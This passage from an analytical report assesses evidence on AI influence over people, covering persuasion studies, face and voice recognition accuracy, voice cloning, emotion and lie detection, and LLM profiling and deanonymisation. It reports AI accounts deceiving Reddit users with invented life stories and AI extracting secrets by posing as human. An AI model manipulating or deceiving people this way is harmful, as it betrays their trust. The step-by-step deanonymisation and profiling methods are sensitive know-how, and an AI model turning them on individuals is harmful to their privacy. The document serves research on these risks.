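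Giving real-world evidence more weight than experiments makes sense for a definition this broad, because one short text conversation cannot show whether an AI can maintain a friendship for years or build a political movement. But the lower estimate does not imply that the experiments were wrong about conversations. An AI may be superb at a ten-minute debate and poor at most other forms of influence. Adoption is also an imperfect measure of how well AI can influence people, since companies may hold back over legal risk or customers' dislike of talking to machines.

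Linch calls the judgement an overall impression with moderate uncertainty, and thinks most researchers in the field would put more weight on the experiments. Experiments may also understate what AI can do because of ethical limits. Linch points to a covert test on Reddit in which AI accounts, some with invented life stories, changed minds more successfully than about 98% of users.

### What missing evidence shows

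Tadepalli and Linch both argue from an absence of evidence. Tadepalli argues that if any campaign or intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible. He finds no sign of them in the 2026 American midterm elections, and little in the covert influence operations that OpenAI has reported since 2024. OpenAI's first report described five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

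The strength of this argument depends on how visible success would be. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that powerful AI steering is in use. If steering would leave public traces 80% of the time, finding none should reduce that belief to about 17%. If it would leave traces only 20% of the time, the belief should fall only to 44%. Both figures assume that no misleading traces would appear if steering were not in use. Finding no traces is therefore good evidence against a mass campaign that moves millions of votes, but poor evidence against the quiet manipulation of one official.

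Modest effects are also hard to detect in elections. Polls in key races in 2026 missed by about four points, so an AI effect of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's reports describe only the operations that it caught, so the best operators may be missing. A campaign aimed at one person would also score badly for spread, even if it achieved everything its operator wanted.

The failures may reflect bad operators more than weak technology. Someone who writes fake replies to fake posts has not shown what a skilled operator could do with the same model. But Tadepalli counts these groups among the most motivated and unscrupulous users of AI, and they have had strong reasons to improve. If success requires skill that state-backed groups struggle to acquire, that limits the threat, though perhaps only temporarily, because a more capable AI might supply the skill.

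Sceptics have good reasons to doubt claims that manipulation is secretly succeeding at a large scale. Advertising agencies and political consultants compete for clients, so a dramatically better method would be hard to keep secret, and rivals would copy it. The randomised campaigns also measure effects whether or not anyone notices the manipulation. But neither argument applies to a state that has one target and doesn't need to attract customers.

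A larger gap is that Tadepalli expressly sets aside AI that controls a platform's recommendations, because he wants to know whether studies of direct communication overstate its real-world impact. This limit is reasonable for his question, but it excludes the operator that Chollet feared. Social network users have already opened the app, so the argument that AI cannot make people listen has little force here. The Verge's objection still applies, since users can get information elsewhere. That limits the platform's power but doesn't show that it is small.

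### What would change each side's mind

A field experiment could persuade the sceptics if people were free to ignore an AI but many still took an action weeks later that required some sacrifice, at a much higher rate than a control group. It would be especially persuasive if the operator had named in advance who would act. A platform's internal records could also persuade them if they showed that a feed tuned to change a particular behaviour did so more effectively than an ordinary feed, by a margin that grew each month. Linch would presumably also raise the real-world estimate if sales teams and campaigns began to adopt AI as quickly as programmers have.

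People who believe that steering already works expect successful operators to hide, so another election without visible manipulation gives them less reason to change their minds. Failed attempts with good data would be much harder for them to explain. For example, independent researchers might gain access to a large platform, let a system adapt to its users for months, and find that it changed a chosen behaviour no more than a fixed series of posts did. Leaked documents showing that an intelligence agency abandoned such a programme because it did not work would also count heavily against their view.

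The view that influence depends on the setting can fit almost any result unless its supporters predict in advance where influence will be strong. They should expect larger effects when people already rely on the system, when the requested action requires little of them, and when they have no other source to consult. If an AI influenced distrustful strangers as much as its regular users, or if access to a second opinion made no difference, the setting would matter much less than they think.

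## How well machines recognise faces and voices

The first of the six premises is that the system can identify the target and keep track of them. This holds almost automatically on a platform where users log in, because the account identifies them. Recognition software matters when people have not logged in, for example when they walk down a street, appear in someone else's photograph or answer the telephone. How well it works depends on the task. Following one known person is much easier than naming everyone in a crowd.

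### How face recognition works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from developers around the world. In *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST scientist Patrick Grother describes how the software works. It first detects the face in an image and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software calculates a similarity score for two lists and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

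The owner of the system chooses the threshold. Scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person.

Recognition involves two basic tasks. Verification checks a claimed identity by comparing two faces, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. Identification compares a face with everyone in a database and returns the closest matches. It is harder because the software has to give a low score to every wrong person.

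Verification and database search can each go wrong in two ways. The system can match pictures of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a miss). For verification, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold for a match. The equivalent for a database search is the false alarm rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, so an accuracy figure means little unless it gives the rates of both errors.

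### What the tests show

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises NIST's verification results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology is one of the companies tested. For each type of photograph, NIST fixed the false match rate and measured how many genuine matches the software missed.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Misses, best algorithm | Misses, median algorithm |
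|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border webcam photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border webcam photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

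With good photographs, the best software almost never fails, even after 12 years of ageing. Kiosk photographs are much harder because nobody supervises the camera, and many faces are tilted downwards or partly out of the frame. The best algorithm misses about one genuine match in 30, and the median algorithm about one in eight. The people at the kiosks were cooperating, so an older test, from March 2023, is closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know about the camera. It used press-style pictures of unposed people, some with hair or hands across their faces, and the best algorithm missed 2.93% of matches at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

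NIST tests face recognition algorithms by searching databases of up to 12 million people. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest round. In the March 2023 results, given in Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people it should have found among 12 million mugshots, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If the software compared the searched face separately with each of the 12 million, that would mean about one false match in every four billion comparisons.

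Face recognition makes more errors when the pictures are worse. According to NEC's *NIST Validation*, the Japanese company's algorithm missed 0.17% of people in NIST's 2022 test when both pictures were mugshots, and 1.2%, about seven times as many, when it searched with webcam pictures. The false alarm rate was 0.1% in both cases.

Grother used his own face to show how much face recognition has improved. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and ran ten algorithms on later, poorer photographs of himself. They ranked him first, with a high score, even from a 2014 picture in full profile. With the hardest photographs, some searches failed to rank him in the top 50.

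He concludes that a leading algorithm will always find someone if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. He makes exceptions for twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks. Young people are also harder to identify because their faces change quickly. In a test with 1.6 million people in the database, a 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored picture was ten years old and dated from their early teens.

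A very poor image can also produce a strong match to the wrong person. Grother gives an example in which a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels scored highly when compared with a stranger's. An operator using a distant security camera therefore risks following the wrong person as well as losing the right one.

### Differences between groups

Error rates in face recognition differ by sex, age and ethnic origin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches mostly to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, because some faces resemble each other and because developers may have trained the software on too few people from a particular group.

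False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Grother describes a 2023 verification algorithm with a threshold meant to produce about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

False alarm rates in database searches vary just as much. In one example from NIST, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to go wrong. That would explain roughly a threefold difference, so most of the gap came from the algorithm's difficulty in telling these women apart. In another NIST example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so an operator can avoid much of the problem by choosing different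 software.

Grother uses a hypothetical example to show how a difference in accuracy combines with the make-up of a database. The database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of one in ten million. The software searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database. It produces about 200 false matches for the first group and eight for the second. The first group therefore has 96% of the false matches, although it makes up only a fifth of the database.

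### Scanning a crowd for a few people

A tiny error rate can still cause many false alerts, because the software makes so many comparisons. For software that compares each face separately with every entry on a list, the chance of a false alert for one passer-by is approximately

false alarm rate = people on the list × false match rate

Grother applies this to a casino that watches for 500 known cheats, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. The chance that an innocent visitor triggers an alert is 500 in a million, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino can expect five false alerts. Suppose that two real cheats also come in and the software catches both. Security staff receive seven alerts, and five of them, or 71%, are wrong. (Grother notes that some algorithms do better than this formula as the list grows.)

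An operator looking for a single person would get far fewer false alerts. With one person on the list instead of 500, the casino would expect a false alert only once in 100 days. An operator might instead try to name every visitor by searching a database of 12 million. NIST measured a 0.3% false alarm rate using mugshots, not casino footage. Even at that rate, the software would give wrong names to about 30 of every 10,000 visitors who were not in the database.

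### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police scan people's faces in the street and compare them with a watchlist. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner says the technology has led to more than 2,100 arrests. He also says that more than three million faces passed the cameras in a year, with 12 false alerts.

From September 2024 to September 2025, live face recognition led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's previous annual report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts over the same period, or about one in 300,000 faces (0.0003%). That is far better than in the casino example, and it shows that a careful operator can keep false alerts rare even in a large crowd.

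A pilot by Britain's railway police shows why the false alert rate per face scanned is not enough to judge a system. The cameras scanned more than 330,000 people at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false alert rate was almost the same as the Met's, but the pilot's only alert was wrong. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist came past, or the cameras missed them.

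Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all of which the force says were correct (Biometric Update, *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*). At the Met's rate, scanning that many faces would produce fewer than one false alert on average, so we can learn little from Sussex having none.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the proportion of Black people among those scanned. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more false alerts involving Black people about 5% of the time, but if only a quarter were, it would do so about once in 2,400 times. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because the software tends to confuse people with others of the same sex and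 origin.

None of these figures measures how many wanted people the cameras missed. The police cannot count them because they do not know which people on their watchlist walked past, whereas NIST knows who is in its test photographs. To estimate how often the cameras miss someone, the police would have to put volunteers on the list and send them past the cameras. An operator following a target would have the same difficulty, because when the system reports nothing, the target may have stayed at home or looked down.

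Most of the Met's facial recognition deployments have used vans, which makes it hard to follow anyone for long. But in Croydon, in south London, the force attached cameras to lampposts and other fixed structures for a pilot from October 2025 to March 2026. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports 173 arrests, about one for every 35 minutes of operation. A permanent network of such cameras would come much closer to continuous tracking than a van parked for an afternoon.

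### How a face search can lead to a wrongful arrest

Detectives often upload a picture of a suspect to face recognition software, which returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are innocent. Grother points out that the algorithm's false alarm rate is then 100%, so avoiding a false match depends on the person who reviews the list.

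People are bad at picking a face out of a list of candidates. Grother cites a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues on software that screens passport applications. Participants looking for an adult's face in such a list were wrong more than half the time, and ordinary passport officers did no better than students. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches wrongly identified them. In both cases, officers treated a resemblance as much stronger evidence than it was. These arrests are consistent with the Met's figures, because the Met sets a high threshold and reports on live alerts, while a search without a threshold always returns a possible suspect.

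In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition, after finding that the chain's system had generated thousands of false matches.

A wrong match usually matters less to an operator who wants to influence people. An advertiser that shows a stranger the wrong offer loses almost nothing. A blackmailer or an intelligence agency has more reason to be careful and can check the match against other information before acting.

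### Naming a stranger

Police watchlists cover only people the police have chosen, but some companies have built much larger databases from photographs on the internet. Clearview AI sells searches of its database mainly to police forces. PimEyes lets the public upload a photograph of a face and see web pages where similar faces appear, and these pages often name the person pictured.

According to Grother, Clearview's software returns only candidates above a threshold. If a first search returns nothing, the investigator can lower the threshold, get one or two leads and check them against what else is known about the case. This is safer than always returning eight faces, but lowering the threshold raises the chance that a lead is a stranger.

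Such services make the first premise plausible for ordinary people as well as suspects. Grother notes that it is easy to get a picture of someone's face from social media, a company website or a wedding album. A target who has kept their picture off the internet is much harder to identify, however good the algorithm, because there is no picture to match.

Smart glasses can let someone run this kind of search on a person in front of them. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and a language model. Their system, I-XRAY, could find the names of strangers they met, and in some cases addresses and other personal details, and send them to a phone. The glasses supplied only the camera, and the students linked products that already existed, so a manufacturer's decision to leave face recognition out of its glasses offers limited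 protection. Conditions still matter, since a face across a table makes a good image while one across a dark street may be only a few dozen pixels wide.

### Recognising a voice

Speaker recognition works much like face recognition. The software removes silence, cuts the remaining speech into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second, and measures how much energy each slice contains at different frequencies. These measurements reflect the size and shape of the speaker's mouth and throat and their habits of speech. A neural network then combines the measurements into one list of numbers, which the software compares with the list from another recording. Identifying the speaker is a different task from speech recognition, which works out the words.

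A short clip is harder to recognise because it contains only a few speech sounds, so the list of numbers computed from it depends too much on which words the person said. Background noise and echoes add sound that did not come directly from the speaker. Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another. People also sound different when they are ill, shouting or speaking a second language.

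NIST tests these difficulties in its speaker recognition evaluations. In 2021, systems had to match voices between telephone calls and video soundtracks, and across English, Mandarin and Cantonese. When both recordings came from the same kind of source, the best voice systems performed about as well as the best face systems on the same people. Systems that combined voice and face did much better than either alone. The 2024 evaluation also included mismatched sources and languages. NIST ranks the systems by a weighted combination of misses and false alarms, so the scores cannot be compared directly with the percentages for faces.

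Grother lists the speaker evaluation as a one-to-one test, meaning it checks whether two recordings come from the same person. That makes it good evidence of how well a bank could verify a caller, but weaker evidence of how well a system could find an unknown voice among millions. The casino arithmetic applies here too. If a system wrongly matched one pair of voices in 1,000 (an invented figure), that might be acceptable for checking a claimed identity. But a search of 10,000 recordings would return about ten wrong people, along with the right one if the system didn't miss them.

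### Cloned voices

Voice cloning weakens speaker recognition because it reproduces the features the software measures. Some cloning systems contain a speaker recognition network, which turns a sample of the target's voice into a list of numbers. A second network then generates new speech to fit that list. The more closely the speech fits, the higher the clone will score on speaker recognition. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get through his bank's telephone security.

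Companies can add a separate program that looks for signs of synthetic speech, but such detectors tend to do worse on cloning methods absent from their training data. Detecting faked photographs of faces presents a similar problem. Grother describes "morphs", passport photographs that blend two people so that both can use the passport. Software that examines only the photograph can catch morphs made by a method it has learned, but it does not generalise to new methods. Comparing the photograph with a live picture of the traveller works better.

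People are not a dependable safeguard either. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people. The listeners recognised the synthetic clips 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

Later clones did better. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, participants correctly identified the artificial ones only about 60% of the time.

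In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025), listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human, but only 62% of real recordings, so they were almost as suspicious of real people as of clones. They judged only 41% of artificial voices that did not copy a particular person to be human.

Participants in all three experiments were warned that some of the voices might be fake. Someone who gets a call in what sounds like their sister's voice has had no such warning, though they can ask about something only she would know. Cloning software has also improved since these tests, so listeners would probably do worse now. A cloned voice may be more useful to an operator than voice recognition, because the target already trusts the person being imitated. Fraudsters have used cloned voices to exploit this trust.

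### What identification gives an operator

A system that tries to steer someone's behaviour has to link what it observes today to the person it tried to influence yesterday. Face and voice recognition can make that link when people aren't logged in to a platform. Where the law and the camera network allow, it can match a face in a shop to a customer record, or connect several sightings to one person's routine. A missed match leaves a gap in the record, while a false match adds somebody else's movements, which could mislead the operator about the target.

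The evidence supports the first premise well when the target is known, has good photographs on file and is often on camera. The support is much weaker for a stranger in a crowd or an unidentified voice on a noisy line.

Even with perfect recognition, an operator would learn little about what the target thinks. Developers train face recognition software to produce nearly the same numbers for a person whether they are smiling or scowling, so those numbers largely leave out the features that might suggest a mood. Programs meant to read emotions are a separate technology with its own problems. A camera outside a clinic may correctly record that a woman went in at nine and came out at ten, but she may be a patient, a cleaner or a friend giving someone a lift. The operator would need other data about her to find out which.

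## What machines can infer about a person and whether it strengthens influence

To learn why the woman went to the clinic and what might influence her, an operator has to combine the camera's record with data such as her posts, purchases and messages. The second of the six premises is that a system can do this well enough to work out what influences a particular person. The third is that this knowledge makes influence more effective. Language models have made it much cheaper to find out facts about people, but there is only weak evidence that such facts help a machine persuade them.

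### Emotions and lies

Most emotion recognition software learns from labelled examples. Annotators look at photographs of faces and choose a word such as "angry" for each one, and a neural network learns to reproduce their choices. The network can reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about what the people in the photographs felt, because the annotators didn't know.

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. Paul Ekman and others argued that each of a few basic emotions produces its own expression in people everywhere. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists with differing views of emotion reviewed more than 1,000 studies. They found that people scowl when angry only about 30% of the time. That is more than chance, but software that relied on scowls would miss most anger. It would also report anger falsely, because people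 scowl when they concentrate or hear a bad joke. The European Union's AI Act cites similar weaknesses and bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Later research partly supports both sides. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that recorded people's faces while they felt an emotion. The full predicted expression appeared about 13% of the time, or 23% if partial expressions counted. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that people make similar faces in similar situations around the world. But the situation doesn't establish what someone feels, since a wedding guest may smile out of politeness. Expressions carry some information on average, but a single expression is poor evidence of what one person feels.

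Emotions are no easier to detect in voices. Software does well on recordings of actors performing an emotion, but everyday speech is subtler. In a 2024 research challenge that used podcast clips, the winning system chose the emotion that listeners had heard, out of eight options, in little more than a third of cases, against one in eight for random guessing. Listeners may also have misjudged what the speaker felt.

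An operator might not need to identify the user's emotion. A system could learn that a particular user tends to close the app soon after a certain change of expression, without classifying the user as bored or angry. This is close to what trevor had in mind, though there is little public evidence that it works better than recording clicks.

Software is also only moderately good at detecting lies from a person's words. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research and combined the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Large language models did no better than much older statistical methods. Trained people who code statements by hand reach about 70%, so lies may leave few traces in language. Poor data may also be limiting accuracy, since only about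 one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify.

As with the casino's face alerts, most accusations will be wrong if lies are rare. If 100 of a person's 1,000 statements are lies, software that correctly classifies 75% of lies and 75% of true statements will flag 75 lies and 225 true statements.

### Personality from online traces

The idea that a computer could judge a person better than their friends can comes largely from research on Facebook likes. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) studied about 58,000 volunteers who shared their likes and took psychological tests. Given one gay and one straight man, a simple statistical model could tell which was which 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85%. Newspapers often misreported these figures as the model's accuracy in classifying individuals. When only a few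 men in a hundred are gay, many of the men such a model labels gay will be straight.

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared the computer with people who knew the volunteers. The computer's estimates of personality correlated on average at 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers to a questionnaire, against 0.49 for human judges. The computer was more accurate than a work colleague with about 10 likes, a family member with 150, and a husband or wife with 300.

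Those comparisons made the computer sound impressive partly because people are not very good at the task. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 lets the computer correctly classify someone as above or below average on a trait about 69% of the time, compared with about 66% for the human judges. A 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, covering several kinds of social media data, found lower average correlations, between 0.29 and 0.40 depending on the trait. Facebook now restricts outsiders' access to likes, so an ordinary advertiser could not repeat the exercise, though Facebook could.

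### What language models can find out

A language model can infer much more specific things, because it can interpret what people write. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who doesn't state their age, sex or city, but complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, mentions the price of a 34D and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A hook turn is a way of turning at a junction that is typical of Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the series first ran in the early 1990s. From these details, a model can infer that the writer is a woman in Melbourne aged between 45 and 50.

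Robin Staab and colleagues (2024) tested such inferences on 520 real Reddit profiles. They asked models for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, and compared the answers with labels from people who had studied the profiles. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. As *SPARC* (2026) points out, the models did not depend on memorising the text in training. *IP-Dialog* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred traits from invented conversations better than human annotators did. Those models are now old, so current ones are probably better.

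An AI agent can profile a person by searching the web, starting with their full name and institution. Chen and colleagues built one that finds documents mentioning the person, filters out namesakes and resolves contradictions between sources. More than 90% of the facts in its profiles were correct, though this figure doesn't measure how much the agent missed. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. The starting information came from sites such as Google Scholar, which suits academics better than people who leave few public traces.

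The agent's most revealing conclusions come from combining sources. In one of the paper's examples, a student posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email with the name hidden, and calls it their "first paper". In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. If that city has only one university, the public list of accepted papers may be enough to identify the student.

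In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of identification on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

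Larger searches used a four-step pipeline. A language model summarises each person's posts. Another program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and uses them to find the 100 closest candidates. A language model then picks the likeliest candidate, and a stronger model checks the choice and reports its confidence. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the pipeline searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compares attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

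These people had publicly linked their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Every person searched for also had an account in the pool. If only one in 20 did, and the pipeline made wrong guesses at the same rate, about one match in six would be wrong. Matching accounts is also much harder when people reveal little. When Lermen and colleagues used only what Reddit users had written about films, and required 90% of matches to be correct, they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

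A target who writes a lot under a pseudonym can therefore no longer rely on the cost of an investigation to protect them. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator. But an operator can now afford to look for thousands of people who would not have been worth an investigator's time.

### Guessing what someone is hiding

An AI system can also learn about a person by asking questions in conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested whether models can discover things that people are trying to conceal. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes games in which 16,000 people talked to a partner and had an incentive to withhold their information if that partner was an AI. Gausen, who works at AISI, called the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets but gave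 no success rates. Late in 2026, AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) again listed inferring hidden information among the abilities its experiments had demonstrated.

In the game, a model may deduce the secret from small clues, but it may also convince the player that it is human, which gives the player less reason to conceal anything. The second method relies more on deception than on inference. It would still help an operator who wants someone's secret, but it would be less useful for analysing a person who never speaks to the system. A player also has much less at stake than someone hiding a debt or an affair.

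### Predicting what a person will do

Facts about someone are useful to an operator mainly if they help predict behaviour. The strongest evidence that they may not help is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. They gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

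The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best machine learning entries were only slightly better than a simple model the organisers ran with just four variables, such as the mother's education and a related measurement from age nine.

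Language models do much better at predicting people's survey answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based only on demographic facts reached 71% on the same measure, so the interviews helped, but most of the accuracy was available without them. The interviews gave no clear advantage in predicting how people played economic games.

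In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested similar "digital twins" in 19 new studies. They built the twins from people's answers to about 500 earlier questions. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2. So a system may do well on familiar survey questions and still have trouble predicting how one person will react to something new.

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. For people who were not in the training data, it assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice they made. Psychological models, each built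 for one kind of experiment, assigned about 57%.

These results are compatible because the tasks are different. Centaur predicts a person's next button press in a controlled task, using similar choices the same person made seconds earlier. The Fragile Families teams had to predict events six years ahead that also depended on landlords, employers and luck. An operator who controls an app and wants to get a user's next click has a task more like Centaur's. An operator who wants someone to leave a job next year faces many of the difficulties that kept the 160 teams from predicting accurately, although the operator, unlike those teams, can keep collecting data.

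None of these tests measured whether a system could predict how a message would change an individual's behaviour. Park and colleagues used their simulated people to repeat five published experiments, but they compared average effects across the group. For the second premise, there is therefore strong evidence that systems can infer facts about people, moderate evidence that they can predict people's answers and immediate choices, and little direct evidence that they can predict what will influence them.

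### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for the third premise is a Facebook experiment by Sandra Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave and Stillwell (2017). They could not see individual users' personality scores, so they aimed advertisements at people who liked pages that were popular with extraverts or introverts. In one test, for a beauty retailer, the advertisement written for extraverts was about dancing like no one was watching, and the one for introverts said that beauty "doesn't have to shout". People who saw the advertisement meant for their group bought 54% more often than people who saw the other one.

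The 54% is a large relative increase in a very small number. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, so if the groups were of equal size, matching raised sales from roughly 10 to 15 per 100,000 people. The campaign also compared matched advertisements with deliberately mismatched ones. Only a later test, which promoted a puzzle game to introverts, compared a matched advertisement with a standard one. The matched version produced about 20% more installations.

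Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned users to the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see each advertisement, and it favours those who seem most likely to respond. Suppose the dancing advertisement appeals to extraverts who regularly shop online. Once the platform detects this, it shows that advertisement to more of them and the quieter one to extraverts who rarely shop online. The dancing advertisement will then produce more sales even if its wording persuades nobody.

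Matz and colleagues replied that the platform's algorithm was very unlikely to explain their results, because matching had an advantage in several campaigns with different products. This consistency makes an accident less likely but does not replace random assignment. A company that only wants sales may not care whether the message persuades people or the platform finds willing buyers. The difference matters a great deal to an operator who has already chosen the target, because the platform cannot replace that person with someone more receptive.

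### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica made psychological targeting famous. In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data from about 270,000 Facebook users. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, which used it to estimate the personalities of American voters. Regulators in Britain and the United States penalised Facebook over its handling of users' data.

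The misuse of data is much better established than any effect on voters. Britain's Information Commissioner examined the company's computers and internal messages, and reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the Commissioner thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff also doubted the models. Staff who worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign said they had used conventional voter data, not the personality profiles. Nobody has published a controlled test showing that the profiles changed votes.

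The case therefore offers little support for the third premise. It does show that an operator can profit from claiming psychological power it has not demonstrated, which is a reason to be cautious about the guaranteed outcomes that Zuboff says companies sell.

### When an AI knows whom it is talking to

Language models removed one obstacle to targeting, because a campaign no longer needs people to write a separate message for each kind of recipient. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested targeting in short online debates, in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters received basic information about their opponent, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without the information, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

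The main comparison was between GPT-4 and human debaters, so the result does not prove that personal data make AI more persuasive, although many people took it that way. Even if one version of a system clearly beats humans and another does not, the two versions may still perform too similarly to tell apart. To measure the value of personal data, a study has to compare the same AI with and without the data, using enough people to detect a small difference.

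*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) made that comparison in experiments with 76,977 British adults, using three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it. The second trained models on earlier conversations together with participants' opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political details. The third used the same information to train a separate model that chose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

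On average, personalisation moved attitudes by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. A typical conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points, so personalisation contributed less than a twentieth of that. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation.

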